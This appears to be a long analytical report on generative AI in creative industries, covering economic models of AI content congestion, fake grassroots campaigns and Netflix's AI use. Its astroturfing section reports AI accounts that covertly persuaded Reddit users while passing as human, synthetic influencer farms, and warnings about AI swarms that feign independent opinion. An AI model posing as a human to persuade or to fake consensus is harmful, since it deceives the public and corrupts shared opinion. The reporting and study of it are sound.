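Under 0.5% of the established artists used AI for most of their posts, although the data would not capture private use for sketches. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted nearly 90% of all AI images. Newcomers who mainly used AI averaged 15 posts a month, ten times as many as established illustrators. On Amazon, by contrast, some established authors adopted AI and published more.

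### Congestion as a cost to everyone else

Neither website's data show directly how much harder people had to search. Zhang and Zhang put that cost into a formula in their model of AI as a supply shock. A viewer's satisfaction with a work is

θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*)

Here *q* is the quality of the work, θ is how much this viewer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is the viewer's loss from congestion, where *D* is the volume of AI content on the platform, β is how much clutter bothers viewers, η sets how quickly volume turns into clutter, and ln is the natural logarithm.

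With β = 2, the value Zhang and Zhang use in their simulation, and η = 1 for simplicity, congestion lowers each viewer's utility by 2 ln 2, or 1.39, when *D* is 1. When *D* is 3, the loss is 2 ln 4, or 2.77. A viewer who values a human-made film at 2 more than its price will watch it when *D* is 1 but not when *D* is 3, even though the film and its price are the same.

Producers have no reason to take this cost into account. Suppose 1,000 of them have made a total volume of 1, or 0.001 each. If one producer adds another 0.001, the total cost to viewers rises by about 0.001 (the model counts the entire audience as 1). If the new items are worth 0.0004 to the producer, the producer gains by releasing them, because other people bear the cost. But if all 1,000 producers do this, they gain 0.4 in total, while *D* rises from 1 to 2 and the audience loses 0.81. Economists call such a cost to others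 an externality.

In the model, AI also lowers prices and serves people who previously could not afford anything, so whether society gains depends on β, which measures how sensitive viewers are to clutter. With β at 0.5, total welfare rises as AI volume increases. At higher values it rises and then falls, and from about 2.5 it declines sharply as AI expands. Zhang and Zhang did not estimate β from data but chose 2 because it makes welfare rise and then fall. Even so, welfare in their baseline comparison is 261% higher with AI than without it, so the harmful case appears only when they make viewers more sensitive to clutter. Their finding that 18% of human creators survive has a similar weakness, because they searched for settings in which some but not all would survive.

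Some of the model's other assumptions may overstate congestion. In the model, every AI item adds to congestion, however good it is, while human-made items add none. Congestion also harms all viewers equally, including someone who only watches three favourite channels. AI quality stays below that of human work, at 65%, whereas in Zou, Shi and Wu's model, as summarised by the University of Florida, the benefits come from AI that reaches expert quality.

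On the stock-image site, sales rose even though the number of new images more than doubled, so congestion can't have outweighed the benefits. But the site has some features that would keep β low. Its staff review every upload and reject near-duplicates, and buyers can filter AI images out of their searches. Congestion is probably worse on YouTube, where viewers can't filter out AI videos.

Zhang and Zhang propose taxing each AI item by the harm it causes, or βη/(1 + η*D*). In their example, the tax is 1 when *D* is 1 and 0.5 when *D* is 3. The tax per item falls as the volume of AI items grows, because one more item makes little difference to an already cluttered feed. This follows from their assumption that harm grows logarithmically with volume. If viewers instead coped with a little clutter but gave up at some point, the tax would have to rise with volume. The platform would also need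 to know which items are AI-generated. As an alternative, they suggest a secure label for verified human creators, which would spare viewers who want human work from searching through the rest.

### Rewarding scarce work without a detector

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) proposes that a platform that cannot tell AI work from human work could pay a fixed bonus for any item whose revenue passes a set threshold.

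In the model, each creator can either make one item by hand, at a cost, or get one from an AI generator for free. Creators choose what their handmade items look like, but the generator's output is random and skewed towards some kinds of picture. Items earn more where there are more viewers per item. The generator therefore oversupplies some niches and undersupplies others, and items in the undersupplied niches earn the most.

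Suppose that 100 people want pictures of golden retrievers playing with a ball and 100 want Shiba Inus. The site has 400 retriever pictures and 25 Shiba pictures, mostly AI-generated. With typical settings for the model's formula, each retriever picture earns its maker 0.30 and each Shiba picture earns 1.20. If drawing by hand costs 1, drawing a Shiba yields a profit of 0.20, while a random AI picture yields 0.35 on average, so nobody draws. If the platform pays a bonus of 0.50 on any picture that earns at least 1, the profit rises to 0.70 for drawing a Shiba and 0.38 for the AI picture, so some creators start drawing Shibas. Each new Shiba picture reduces what the others earn, and the incentive ends when there are 36, because any more would push their earnings below the threshold.

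The platform benefits too, because viewers engage more when the supply matches what they want. Chaimanowong contrasts the bonus with funds such as the Shutterstock Contributor Fund, which pay contributors for training data in proportion to how much they upload. Without a reliable way to detect AI images, such a fund can reward people for uploading them in bulk.

The bonus would fail if creators could easily steer the generator. Chaimanowong argues that steering AI towards a precise result takes effort. That may be true of one illustration of a particular dog, but makers of AI microdramas quickly copy each other's hits, so a neglected niche may not stay neglected for long. The model also gives all items in a niche an equal chance of being liked. In most markets a few hits earn far more than the rest, so a revenue threshold would send much of the bonus money to titles that were already doing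 well.

### Paying for training data

Many creators want AI companies to pay for the works they train on. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how such payments could reduce creators' sales while raising their income. It models a platform that sells creators' work alongside its own AI generator, trained on that work. Some stock-photo sites already do this.

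If creators aren't paid for training data, they earn only from sales. If the weaker creator sells too little to cover the cost of staying, she leaves and takes her work out of the training data, which makes the AI worse. To prevent this, the platform keeps the price of creators' work low enough that she still finds buyers. If the platform has to share its AI revenue with creators, that income is enough to keep her, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It then raises the price of creators' work and moves customers to the AI.

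The table's values come from the model's formulas for two creators whose work has a quality of 0.8 and 0.6. The creators receive half of the revenue, and staying on the platform costs the weaker one 0.025. The AI's quality is zero before it trains on their work.

| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Price of AI content | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
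| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing the stronger creator | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| Buyers choosing AI | – | 60% | 95% |
| Income of the weaker creator | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.166 |
| Income of the stronger creator | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Platform's profit | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.13 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

In the last two columns, the AI's quality and cost are the same and only the price of creators' work changes. That change takes the weaker creator from 10% of buyers to none, but her income rises more than sixfold. Buyers are worse off because the platform charges AI customers the full amount they are willing to pay, and fewer people can buy from a creator at a lower price. The platform also earns less, so with these numbers it would pay for data only if the law required it.

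Luo and colleagues call the weaker creator "displaced", but she stays on the platform and earns more, so she is not crowded out in the usual sense. Her position is fragile, though, because nobody buys her pictures. Her income depends on the platform's continuing need for her data, which the platform can no longer access in the model if she leaves. An outside company that has already copied her pictures has no such reason to keep her happy, whether or not it pays for them. The result also weakens if prompting the AI is laborious, because some buyers then return to the creators.

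### From still images to video

Waikar's article on the stock-image study describes the findings as a glimpse into the future of music, novels and films. The direction of the effects probably carries over to video, since both sites saw a rush of AI newcomers, and established artists on both produced less and moved away from the most crowded subjects. The size of the effects may not carry over.

The market for stock images could grow because an editor who finds a suitable picture can license it for an article that would otherwise have had none. The 82% rise in sales may partly reflect such purchases. A quarter of AI's image sales came at the expense of human-made images. Viewing time can't grow in the same way, so AI video could take a larger share of its hours from new human-made video, unless those hours come mostly from old shows or games.

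Video makers also can't cut back as gradually as illustrators, who can draw slightly fewer pictures when they earn less and keep going for years out of enthusiasm. A live-action series needs someone to pay its actors and crew before filming starts, so a modest fall in expected income can stop the production altogether. This helps explain why live-action shoots in China fell so quickly.

Comic artists were protected because one generation of software was bad at keeping characters consistent. A serial drama needs the same consistency, since a character's face has to stay the same from shot to shot, and by 2026 some AI microdramas managed this well enough to become hits. Comic artists may therefore have faced the same pressure since then as illustrators did in 2022, but Kim and colleagues' data end in March 2023, too early to show it.

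## Fake grassroots campaigns: synthetic opinions, fans and reviews

A fake grassroots campaign needs hundreds of supposed strangers who don't sound alike, and language models are good at giving each one a different voice.

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is coordinated activity disguised as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. Organisers used to either pay people to post, which produced believable comments but cost money for each one, or copy the same text across many accounts. Copying was cheap but easy to catch, because platforms look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. A model that writes varied posts and answers replies makes believable comments almost as cheap as copied ones. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products* described an early commercial service that replied to Reddit discussions and recommended its clients'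 products.

Nobody knows how much online opinion is fake. Joe Lim, whose company Floodify ran 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak, estimated in New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026) that 90% of what people see online is disguised advertising. He sold such advertising for three years and cited no count to support the estimate. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group of European public broadcasters, examined at least 17.5 million comments left over a year on the broadcasters' Instagram and Facebook accounts. It found bot-driven hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam, with more coordinated fake activity about Iran than about any other topic. The study doesn't estimate what share of the comments was AI-generated, because coordination doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote them.

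### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

The best evidence that AI-written opinions can persuade comes from an experiment on people who did not know they were in one. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders, even partly, awards the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts there. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

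- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier posts.
- In the community condition, the researchers used a model that they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

A researcher read every comment before it was posted. The table compares the results with those of human users who replied directly to a post.

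| Author of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies did better than about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. Tailoring replies to the poster was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it added only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

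The size of the AI advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analyzed only 478 because they discarded posts that later disappeared. If none of the missing posts would have brought a delta, and the human rate stayed the same, the AI rates would fall to between 4% and 8%, still above the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, close to the top of this range. Its larger comment count probably includes follow-up replies and some comments that the accounts posted after the draft.

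A delta is also a modest concession from someone who asked to hear the other side, and the experiment did not check whether the change of mind lasted. It tested how well individual accounts argued, whereas astroturfing mainly aims to make an opinion look popular. It does show that AI comments can pass as human, since no user of the forum suggested in four months that AI had written them.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers argued that earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, and so could not show how persuasion works in ordinary life. As planned, they told the forum only at the end. The moderators then informed its users of an "unauthorized experiment", and Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho (2025). Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported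 that the moderators rejected the study's novelty as an excuse. The researchers, who had left their names off the draft, gave up on publishing it.

The case against the experiment is strong. Its subjects had come to argue with other people and had not consented to take part, and in one condition software guessed their ethnicity and politics. The researchers could have tested persuasion on volunteers who knew that some of the commenters might be AI. The draft ends with a reasonable recommendation that platforms get better at detecting AI accounts.

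### What a fake audience costs

"Clipping" is a cheap way for marketers to buy attention that looks unpaid. An agency pays people to post short excerpts from a client's song, film or podcast on accounts that look like those of ordinary users. Clippers usually earn $1 or $2 per thousand views, about five to nine times the roughly 22 cents per thousand that the owner of the AI kitten channel on YouTube earned.

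Clients pay about $1 per thousand views for clipping, compared with roughly $10 for a billboard and $30 or more for a television advertisement. An official TikTok advertisement can cost ten times as much as clipping and carries a label. Clients pay nothing for views beyond the agreed budget. One agency founder told New York Magazine that a campaign costing under $10,000 had brought nearly 100 million views, at about 10 cents per thousand.

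The start-up Doublespeed, which received $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, replaced the clippers with AI. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported that clients could direct thousands of social media accounts at once. AI created the accounts and their posts, and people did the last 5% of the work. Co-founder Zuhair Lakhani said that many businesses used the service for marketing in place of human creators. According to Futurism's *Spam as Service*, the service cost between $1,500 and $7,500 a month. To match clipping at $1 per thousand views, it would have to deliver 1.5 million views a month for the lower fee and 7.5 million for the higher one.

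A hacker revealed that Doublespeed, a phone farm backed by a16z, was running at least hundreds of AI-generated TikTok accounts, which promoted products, often without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. He said he told the company about the security hole on 31 October 2025, and he could still get in when 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* appeared in December. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* (2025) adds that TikTok labelled the accounts in question as AI-generated. That label doesn't show that someone paid for the post. In a later breach, an intruder tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm*.

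### Fake fans in music, film and games

The music industry's best-known case became public because Jesse Coren and Andrew Spelman, co-founders of the marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects, described it in a live Billboard interview at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026. They said they post a client's song from many accounts to give the impression that it is catching on, which they call "trend simulation". They also run "narrative campaigns", in which the accounts praise the client in comment sections. Coren reasoned that most people adopt the first comment they see as their own opinion, even if they haven't heard the album.

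Chaotic Good's clients included Geese, a Brooklyn rock band that suddenly became fashionable in 2025. A Wired headline called the enthusiasm for the band a "psyop" (psychological operation). Michigan Public (2026) contrasts the outrage with the calm response to creators who openly advertise makeup or clothes. Chaotic Good removed all its clients' names from its website. Its methods do not depend on AI, though a language model would make the comments cheaper to write.

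Fake fans probably did not make Geese popular. Garbage Day's *The Geese Psyop Is A Psyop* notes that Rolling Stone and the New York Times were writing about the band in 2021. A social media analyst found three TikTok accounts that seemed to belong to Chaotic Good. The largest had about 64,000 followers and a couple of hit videos, but some of its videos had only a few hundred views. Garbage Day has tracked music charts and social media for years, and finds that streaming success usually causes posts about the music, not the reverse.

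In *Chaotic Good, Explained*, Levin (2026) looked for traces of the campaigns in the data and found nothing conclusive. Geese's TikTok posts draw many comments, but not exceptionally many for an artist with a similar following. This is a weak test, because it covers only the band's own posts, and narrative campaigns also involve commenting on other people's. The ticket sales are harder to explain by marketing. By late July, 22 of the 28 dates on the band's tour had sold out, although its biggest song had only just over 30 million streams. Kristin Robinson, the Billboard journalist who conducted the interview, told Levin that such campaigns "usually don't work" and that the song has to be very good.

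Even when a campaign seems to succeed, its effect is hard to measure. When Justin Bieber headlined the Coachella festival in April 2026, someone was offering people up to a dollar per thousand views to post clips of his performance. In the week ending 16 April, streams of his songs rose by 171% to 664 million. But the performance itself had reached a huge crowd and millions of viewers on YouTube, so the clips may have added a lot or almost nothing.

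The evidence is thinner for film and television. New York Magazine's reporter saw clipping campaigns for the Netflix series *The Night Agent*, Apple TV+'s *For All Mankind*, a new film in the *Insidious* horror series and a Michael Jackson biopic. The studios' representatives didn't respond. Agencies may sometimes run unsolicited campaigns to attract clients, so these campaigns don't prove that any studio paid for them.

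The video game marketing agency Trap Plan published its own account of promoting *War Robots: Frontiers* on Reddit. Spilled's *Marketing agency publicly brags about running deceptive astroturfing campaign* repeats the agency's figures of 2,420 upvotes, about 60 a post, and roughly 1,500 installations. According to Kotaku, the agency's chief executive wrote that most players hadn't realised "they were part of a marketing effort". PC Gamer's *Game marketing company takes down blog post* reported that he later said the agency had used no bots or fake accounts and had acted on its own initiative. Players had found new accounts with hidden histories posting nearly identical comments in the same discussions. AI could have varied the wording of those comments for almost nothing, leaving players less evidence to find.

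### AI-written reviews

An AI-written review is not necessarily fake, since a real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint. People can also invent praise without AI. In an early study of restaurant reviews on Yelp and product reviews on Amazon, Samsun Knight and Yakov Bart found that reviewers who used generative AI wrote more, and that the quality of their reviews fell. Their findings are of little help in estimating how many reviewers are invented. AI detectors are also of limited help because many reviews are too short for them to classify reliably.

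When the text of a fake review is free, the cost of posting it depends on the site's other requirements. The game store Steam accepts reviews only from people who have bought the game, so 100 fake reviews of a $20 game would cost an outsider $2,000. A developer that bought its own game would get most of the money back, so the requirement protects better against hostile rivals than against dishonest developers.

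The game *Starsand Island* shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible for suspicious reviews. Its developer, Seed Sparkle Lab, complained about a wave of suspicious positive reviews, denied involvement and wondered whether someone was overpraising the game as an attack. The studio noted that this would be expensive, although it believed that some accounts had asked for refunds afterwards. PC Gamer's *Please let us focus on making our game in peace* found no surviving positive review marked as refunded. No one has shown who wrote the reviews or whether they were AI-generated.

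### What fake engagement does to recommendations

*Clipping campaigns* (Kahlert, 2026) describes how mass-posting clips, with captions and comments written to steer people's opinions, leads recommendation algorithms to register a viral moment. Reporters may then cover it as a trend, and their coverage turns it into a real one. The campaign fails if real users scroll past the clips, so a fake crowd can give a song a chance to be heard, but listeners still decide whether it becomes a hit.

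Suppose a platform gives a wider trial to the ten songs with the most early views out of every hundred. A label can push its song past a better one by buying 10,000 extra views, which cost $10 at the clipping rate. If all hundred labels do the same, the ranking returns to what it was and every label is $10 poorer. A label that wants to get ahead again then has to buy 20,000. Musicians who can't or won't pay lose out. Dan Brahmy, who runs the bot-detection company Cyabra, compares this to a football league where every club but one has bribed the referee.

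Labels pay for clipping because of its potential return. A Hollywood talent agency executive told New York Magazine that buying fake streams brings a fixed number of plays, whereas clipping offers a chance of a hundredfold return because it might set off real enthusiasm. Fake streams still suit operators who run bots for royalties, because they want the plays themselves. Clipping therefore draws money that might have gone to labelled advertising into posts made to look spontaneous. A studio that uses social media trends to decide what to make next may then be responding to its competitors' marketing.

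Fake engagement weakens Waldfogel's argument that a flood of new titles can help audiences, because people sift through titles largely by views, ratings and comments. Those signals matter most for unknown works, whose popularity is also the cheapest to fake. Fake engagement could also mislead researchers who, like Reimers and Waldfogel, estimate readership from ratings.

A recommendation planted on Reddit may also reach people who have never opened the forum, through AI tools that cite it. ReddVisible, a newsletter about marketing on Reddit, cites a finding by the analytics firm Semrush that in May Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search. Reddit says it now catches 25,000 spam posts and comments and blocks 23 million spam views a day, but these numbers cover only what its software recognised.

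Platforms have mixed motives for acting against these campaigns, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in advertising. TikTok removed a set of clips promoting a country singer after New York Magazine sent them to the company. Instagram has said that it will stop recommending accounts that mostly share other people's material without meaningful editing, but many clippers do edit.

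### AI swarms and measured reach

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) warns about swarms of AI-controlled accounts. The accounts in a swarm keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. A swarm could join many separate communities and make a fringe view look widely shared. Since people form opinions partly by seeing what others think, they might treat a thousand planted comments as a thousand independent judgements. The article also warns of mass harassment that looks spontaneous, and of fake chatter written for web crawlers so that future AI models learn from it.

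Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. They also acknowledge that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from the 2016 Twitter posts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a covert propaganda operation, and that 1% of users saw 70% of those posts. They attribute these results partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove.

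Campaigns that used AI have also had trouble finding an audience so far. Typical posts by an Iranian operation in 2025 had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI found no evidence that the China-linked comments described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) spread meaningfully. In August 2026 it reported that a Russian operation with a fake think tank had reached relatively small audiences.

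The October 2026 report on banned Russian and Iranian accounts describes an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The operators also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to help polish articles and pitch them to editors. However, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The London-based Middle East Monitor alone ran at least 21.

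NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the campaigns OpenAI examined, stories placed in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago.

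These results are consistent with the Zurich experiment, in which AI replies often persuaded posters on r/changemyview who had asked for replies and read them. A new account on X, by contrast, has no readers, and better-written comments don't attract any. The Iranian operators, like the makers of AI microdramas, could produce as much as they liked but lacked an audience until they used a news site's.

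OpenAI's figures probably understate the problem because they cover only operators who used its models and got caught. The company also has an interest in showing that abuse of its products does little harm. Even at 250 views each, 5,000 posts a day would get 1.25 million views a day, although a clipping agency would sell that many for about $1,250.

More importantly, people ran these operations, so none was a swarm in Schroeder and colleagues' sense. OpenAI remarked that the October ones "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Their low reach is good evidence that easily generated text alone achieves little, but much weaker evidence about accounts that spend months making friends in a community before they push anything.

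Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for suspicious coordination, with public audits, and to offer users an optional filter that marks likely swarm posts. Platforms can look for coordination without judging whether posts are true. But real protests and fan communities also post in sudden bursts, so a detector that is too strict would silence genuine grassroots campaigns.

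### The law on fake engagement

In the United States, the main law is the Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 2024. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Early Reviews Are In* (2026), companies may not solicit reviews from employees or relatives without disclosure, suppress negative reviews, or pass off a website they control as an independent source of reviews. The rule also bans selling, buying or using fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers and views. The FTC can take violators straight to federal court and seek civil penalties, as The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

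The FTC began enforcement in December 2025 by sending warning letters to ten companies about conduct such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, or using reviews by people who had never tried the product. Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* reported that on 11 May 2026 the Department of Justice and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service and its owner, partly under the rule. The complaint asks for civil penalties. These cases concern ordinary fake reviews and don't depend on the use of AI.

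In the one prominent case against an AI review tool, the FTC reached a settlement in 2024 with Rytr, which sold AI writing assistants, including one for generating consumer reviews. In December 2025 the agency reopened the case on its own initiative and cancelled the settlement order, a step that DLA Piper (2025) calls exceptionally rare. A business that posts fake reviews still risks a penalty, whether or not AI wrote them, but the makers of the tools face less legal risk.

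The rule's ban on fake views fits clipping poorly. Views bought from bots are fake, but a clip that real people watch has real views, and the deception is in hiding that someone paid for it. The case against clippers therefore probably rests more on the rules about undisclosed advertising than on this ban.

In either case, a large fine deters people only if they expect to pay it. A clip with 100,000 views earns its maker about $100. If one undisclosed clip counted as one violation, an approximately one-in-530 chance of paying the maximum penalty would cancel that gain. None of the agency operators who spoke to New York Magazine had heard of an FTC investigation into anyone in their business. When the magazine asked the FTC whether it planned to act against clippers, a spokesperson declined to comment.

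## Hollywood studios and streaming services: how incumbents respond

Clipping campaigns, bulk YouTube channels and free serial dramas compete for the same evening hours as a Netflix series. A trader quoted in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) counted games, TikTok, Facebook videos and YouTube Shorts among Netflix's rivals, along with Disney and HBO. Several big American film and television companies have lost some of their share of viewing while YouTube's has grown. There is little evidence so far that AI-made videos caused the loss.

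### Who has the television screen

The measurement firm Nielsen estimates each month how Americans divide their television time. In August 2026, YouTube had 15.8%, its highest share ever, and Netflix had 7.7%, according to Rijo (2026), *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*. A year earlier, YouTube had 13.1% and Netflix had 8.7%, according to TheWrap's *YouTube, Disney, Netflix Hold Steady as Top 3 Most-Watched for August*. The streaming services of Disney, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery together had 10.1% in August 2026, about two thirds of YouTube's share.

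Most of these companies also own broadcast or cable channels, so their streaming services account for only part of their viewing. The table shows each company's share of all television viewing time in April, as reported in *Nielsen*, a MediaPost trade article.

| Company | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disney | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| NBCUniversal and Versant (its former cable channels) | 8.2% | 8.2% |
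| Paramount | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Netflix | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Fox | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Total | 42.1% | 41.1% |

The five together lost one percentage point in a year, about as much as Paramount alone. Netflix gained in April and lost in August, probably because its share depends heavily on what it has just released. The summer of 2025 was unusually good for the company, with a new season of *Wednesday* and the film *Happy Gilmore 2*. Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported its highest quarterly share of viewing ever in the United States and Britain. In July 2026 the football World Cup lifted Fox to 7.8% and helped NBCUniversal and Versant reach 9.2%, according to Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026). Netflix is also buying live events, and expects to spend 5% of its content budget on them this year.

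These figures may overstate streaming's share of viewing. An opinion column, MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), accuses Nielsen of knowingly publishing inflated streaming figures while advertisers were negotiating their television budgets. Nielsen warns that the chart doesn't match the ratings used to price advertising, and it will change its method starting with the September data. Comparing one August with the next is more reliable than using either figure alone.

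Viewing that moves from Netflix to YouTube does not necessarily go to AI videos, because YouTube also carries interviews, music and Pete Kelly's histories, as well as the AI channels that imitate them. Nielsen records only which service is on the screen. In August, YouTube viewing rose 9% among adults aged 50 and over, while children were going back to school. Nobody has measured how much YouTube viewing goes to AI videos. If the share were one twentieth, which is only a guess, AI videos would account for 0.8% of all television time, half of what Peacock, NBCUniversal's streaming service, receives. AI videos may also be taking time on phones, where people watch Shorts, but Nielsen's chart covers only television sets.

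### Netflix's income

Netflix's revenue growth slowed from 16% in the first quarter of 2026 to 13% in the second and 12% in the third, when revenue reached $12.87 billion. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) reports that third-quarter profit rose by 44% to $3.66 billion. Much of that increase reflects a tax dispute in Brazil that had lowered profit a year earlier. The dispute reduced the operating margin in the year-earlier quarter by at least 3.5 points, or about $400 million. Adding this back, and ignoring any tax effects, gives profit growth of roughly 25%.

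Investors were more worried about the future. Netflix cut its forecast for advertising sales, and its shares fell. If AI videos were hurting Netflix, the harm would probably appear early in advertising, because YouTube and TikTok sell to the same advertisers. But a weaker forecast has many possible causes, including competition for advertising budgets from human-made videos on YouTube.

### What Netflix uses AI for

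Netflix told shareholders in July 2026 that its partners had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles so far that year. Most of the work was in post-production. Cartoon Brew's *Netflix Used GenAI Workflows On Nearly 300 Titles This Year So Far* names three of them: the Indian series *Glory*, Brazil's *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. The tools filled out crowds and created historical battles and wide opening shots.

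In October, at the Busan film festival, the Netflix production executive Sung Q Lee again gave the figure as "about 300". The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* described this as the total for the past few years. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the year's count would have reached about 450 by then, so Lee was probably repeating the July figure. The uses he listed were planning shots before filming, designing sets, editing and visual effects.

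Netflix hasn't defined what counts as using AI, so one title might have used it for a few set sketches and another for several minutes of finished footage. Judging by the tasks listed, few if any of the 300 titles are AI-generated in the way that most Chinese microdramas now are, so it would be a mistake to count them as part of a surge in AI-generated titles.

Eyeline, Netflix's visual effects studio, usually starts with a real performance. Mohsen Mousavi, an Eyeline vice-president, said at a conference in Turin that his team doesn't generate shots from written prompts. It uses AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or even camera position after the actor has finished the scene, according to Film Pro's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»* (2026). Mousavi thinks generative models can do 60% to 70% of the work, but that the rest is what matters in cinema.

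Netflix bought InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's AI company, for $587 million in March 2026, according to *Netflix utilise déjà l'IA générative sur près de 300 séries et films* (Grumiaux, 2026). Netflix's new unit, INKubator, will make animated shorts and specials. Job advertisements described it as built around generative AI, but after Cartoon Brew reported on them, Netflix called it an "artist-led animation incubator" and said that its main animation studio would keep its traditional methods.

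### How much it saves

Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said that *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, made "twice as fast and at half the cost". If each of the series' five episodes lasts an hour, that footage is about 6% of the running time. If those minutes would otherwise have cost the same as the rest, halving their cost saves about 3% of the budget. Reconstructed battles cost more than interviews, however. If the AI-enhanced minutes would have cost five times as much as the others, the saving is about 12%, still far below the two thirds to nine tenths that AI saves on a microdrama.

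Sarandos also said that productions would often have left out such shots because they couldn't afford them. In those cases AI made the programme a little more expensive, and perhaps better, rather than saving money.

The Korean director Kang Yun-sung, who spoke at the same Busan event, calculated that AI would cut the cost of his forthcoming film *The Gulf of Aden* by around 40%, through cheaper effects and a shorter shoot. This is the largest saving reported for a feature film.

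Netflix does not plan to spend less overall. Its content budget rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025. The company expects a 10% increase in 2026, which would bring the budget to $18.8 billion, though Gerut puts it at up to $20 billion. Sarandos said the savings would probably go into more programmes. From 2027 Netflix will publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether those programmes attract viewers.

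### The rules for Netflix's partners

Netflix published its rules in August 2025, a few months after *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series, became its first original production to include finished AI footage. Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025) reports that producers must disclose every use of generative AI, but that only some uses need approval from Netflix's lawyers. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* sets out five conditions for partners to check:

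1. The output does not copy recognisable features of material that the production doesn't own.
2. The tools do not store production data or train on it.
3. Where possible, the tools run in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and will not appear in the finished programme.
5. AI does not replace performances, or work that a union contract covers, without consent.

A partner who can't confirm all five conditions has to ask Netflix first. *The American Experiment* would have failed the fourth, which leads to further review, not a ban. Partners always need written approval for some uses, such as generating a main character or key setting, or entering personal data or unreleased footage into an AI tool. The rules also forbid presenting invented scenes as authentic, which matters most for documentaries.

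The disclosure goes to Netflix, which has not published a list of the 300 titles. By contrast, Chinese microdramas that use AI must now display a notice in every episode.

### Lawsuits over characters

The studios object when AI companies use their films without permission. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They complained that subscribers could ask for characters such as Darth Vader or the Minions and get recognisable pictures of them. Midjourney replied that training on copyrighted pictures was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney that September, and the same month all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo.

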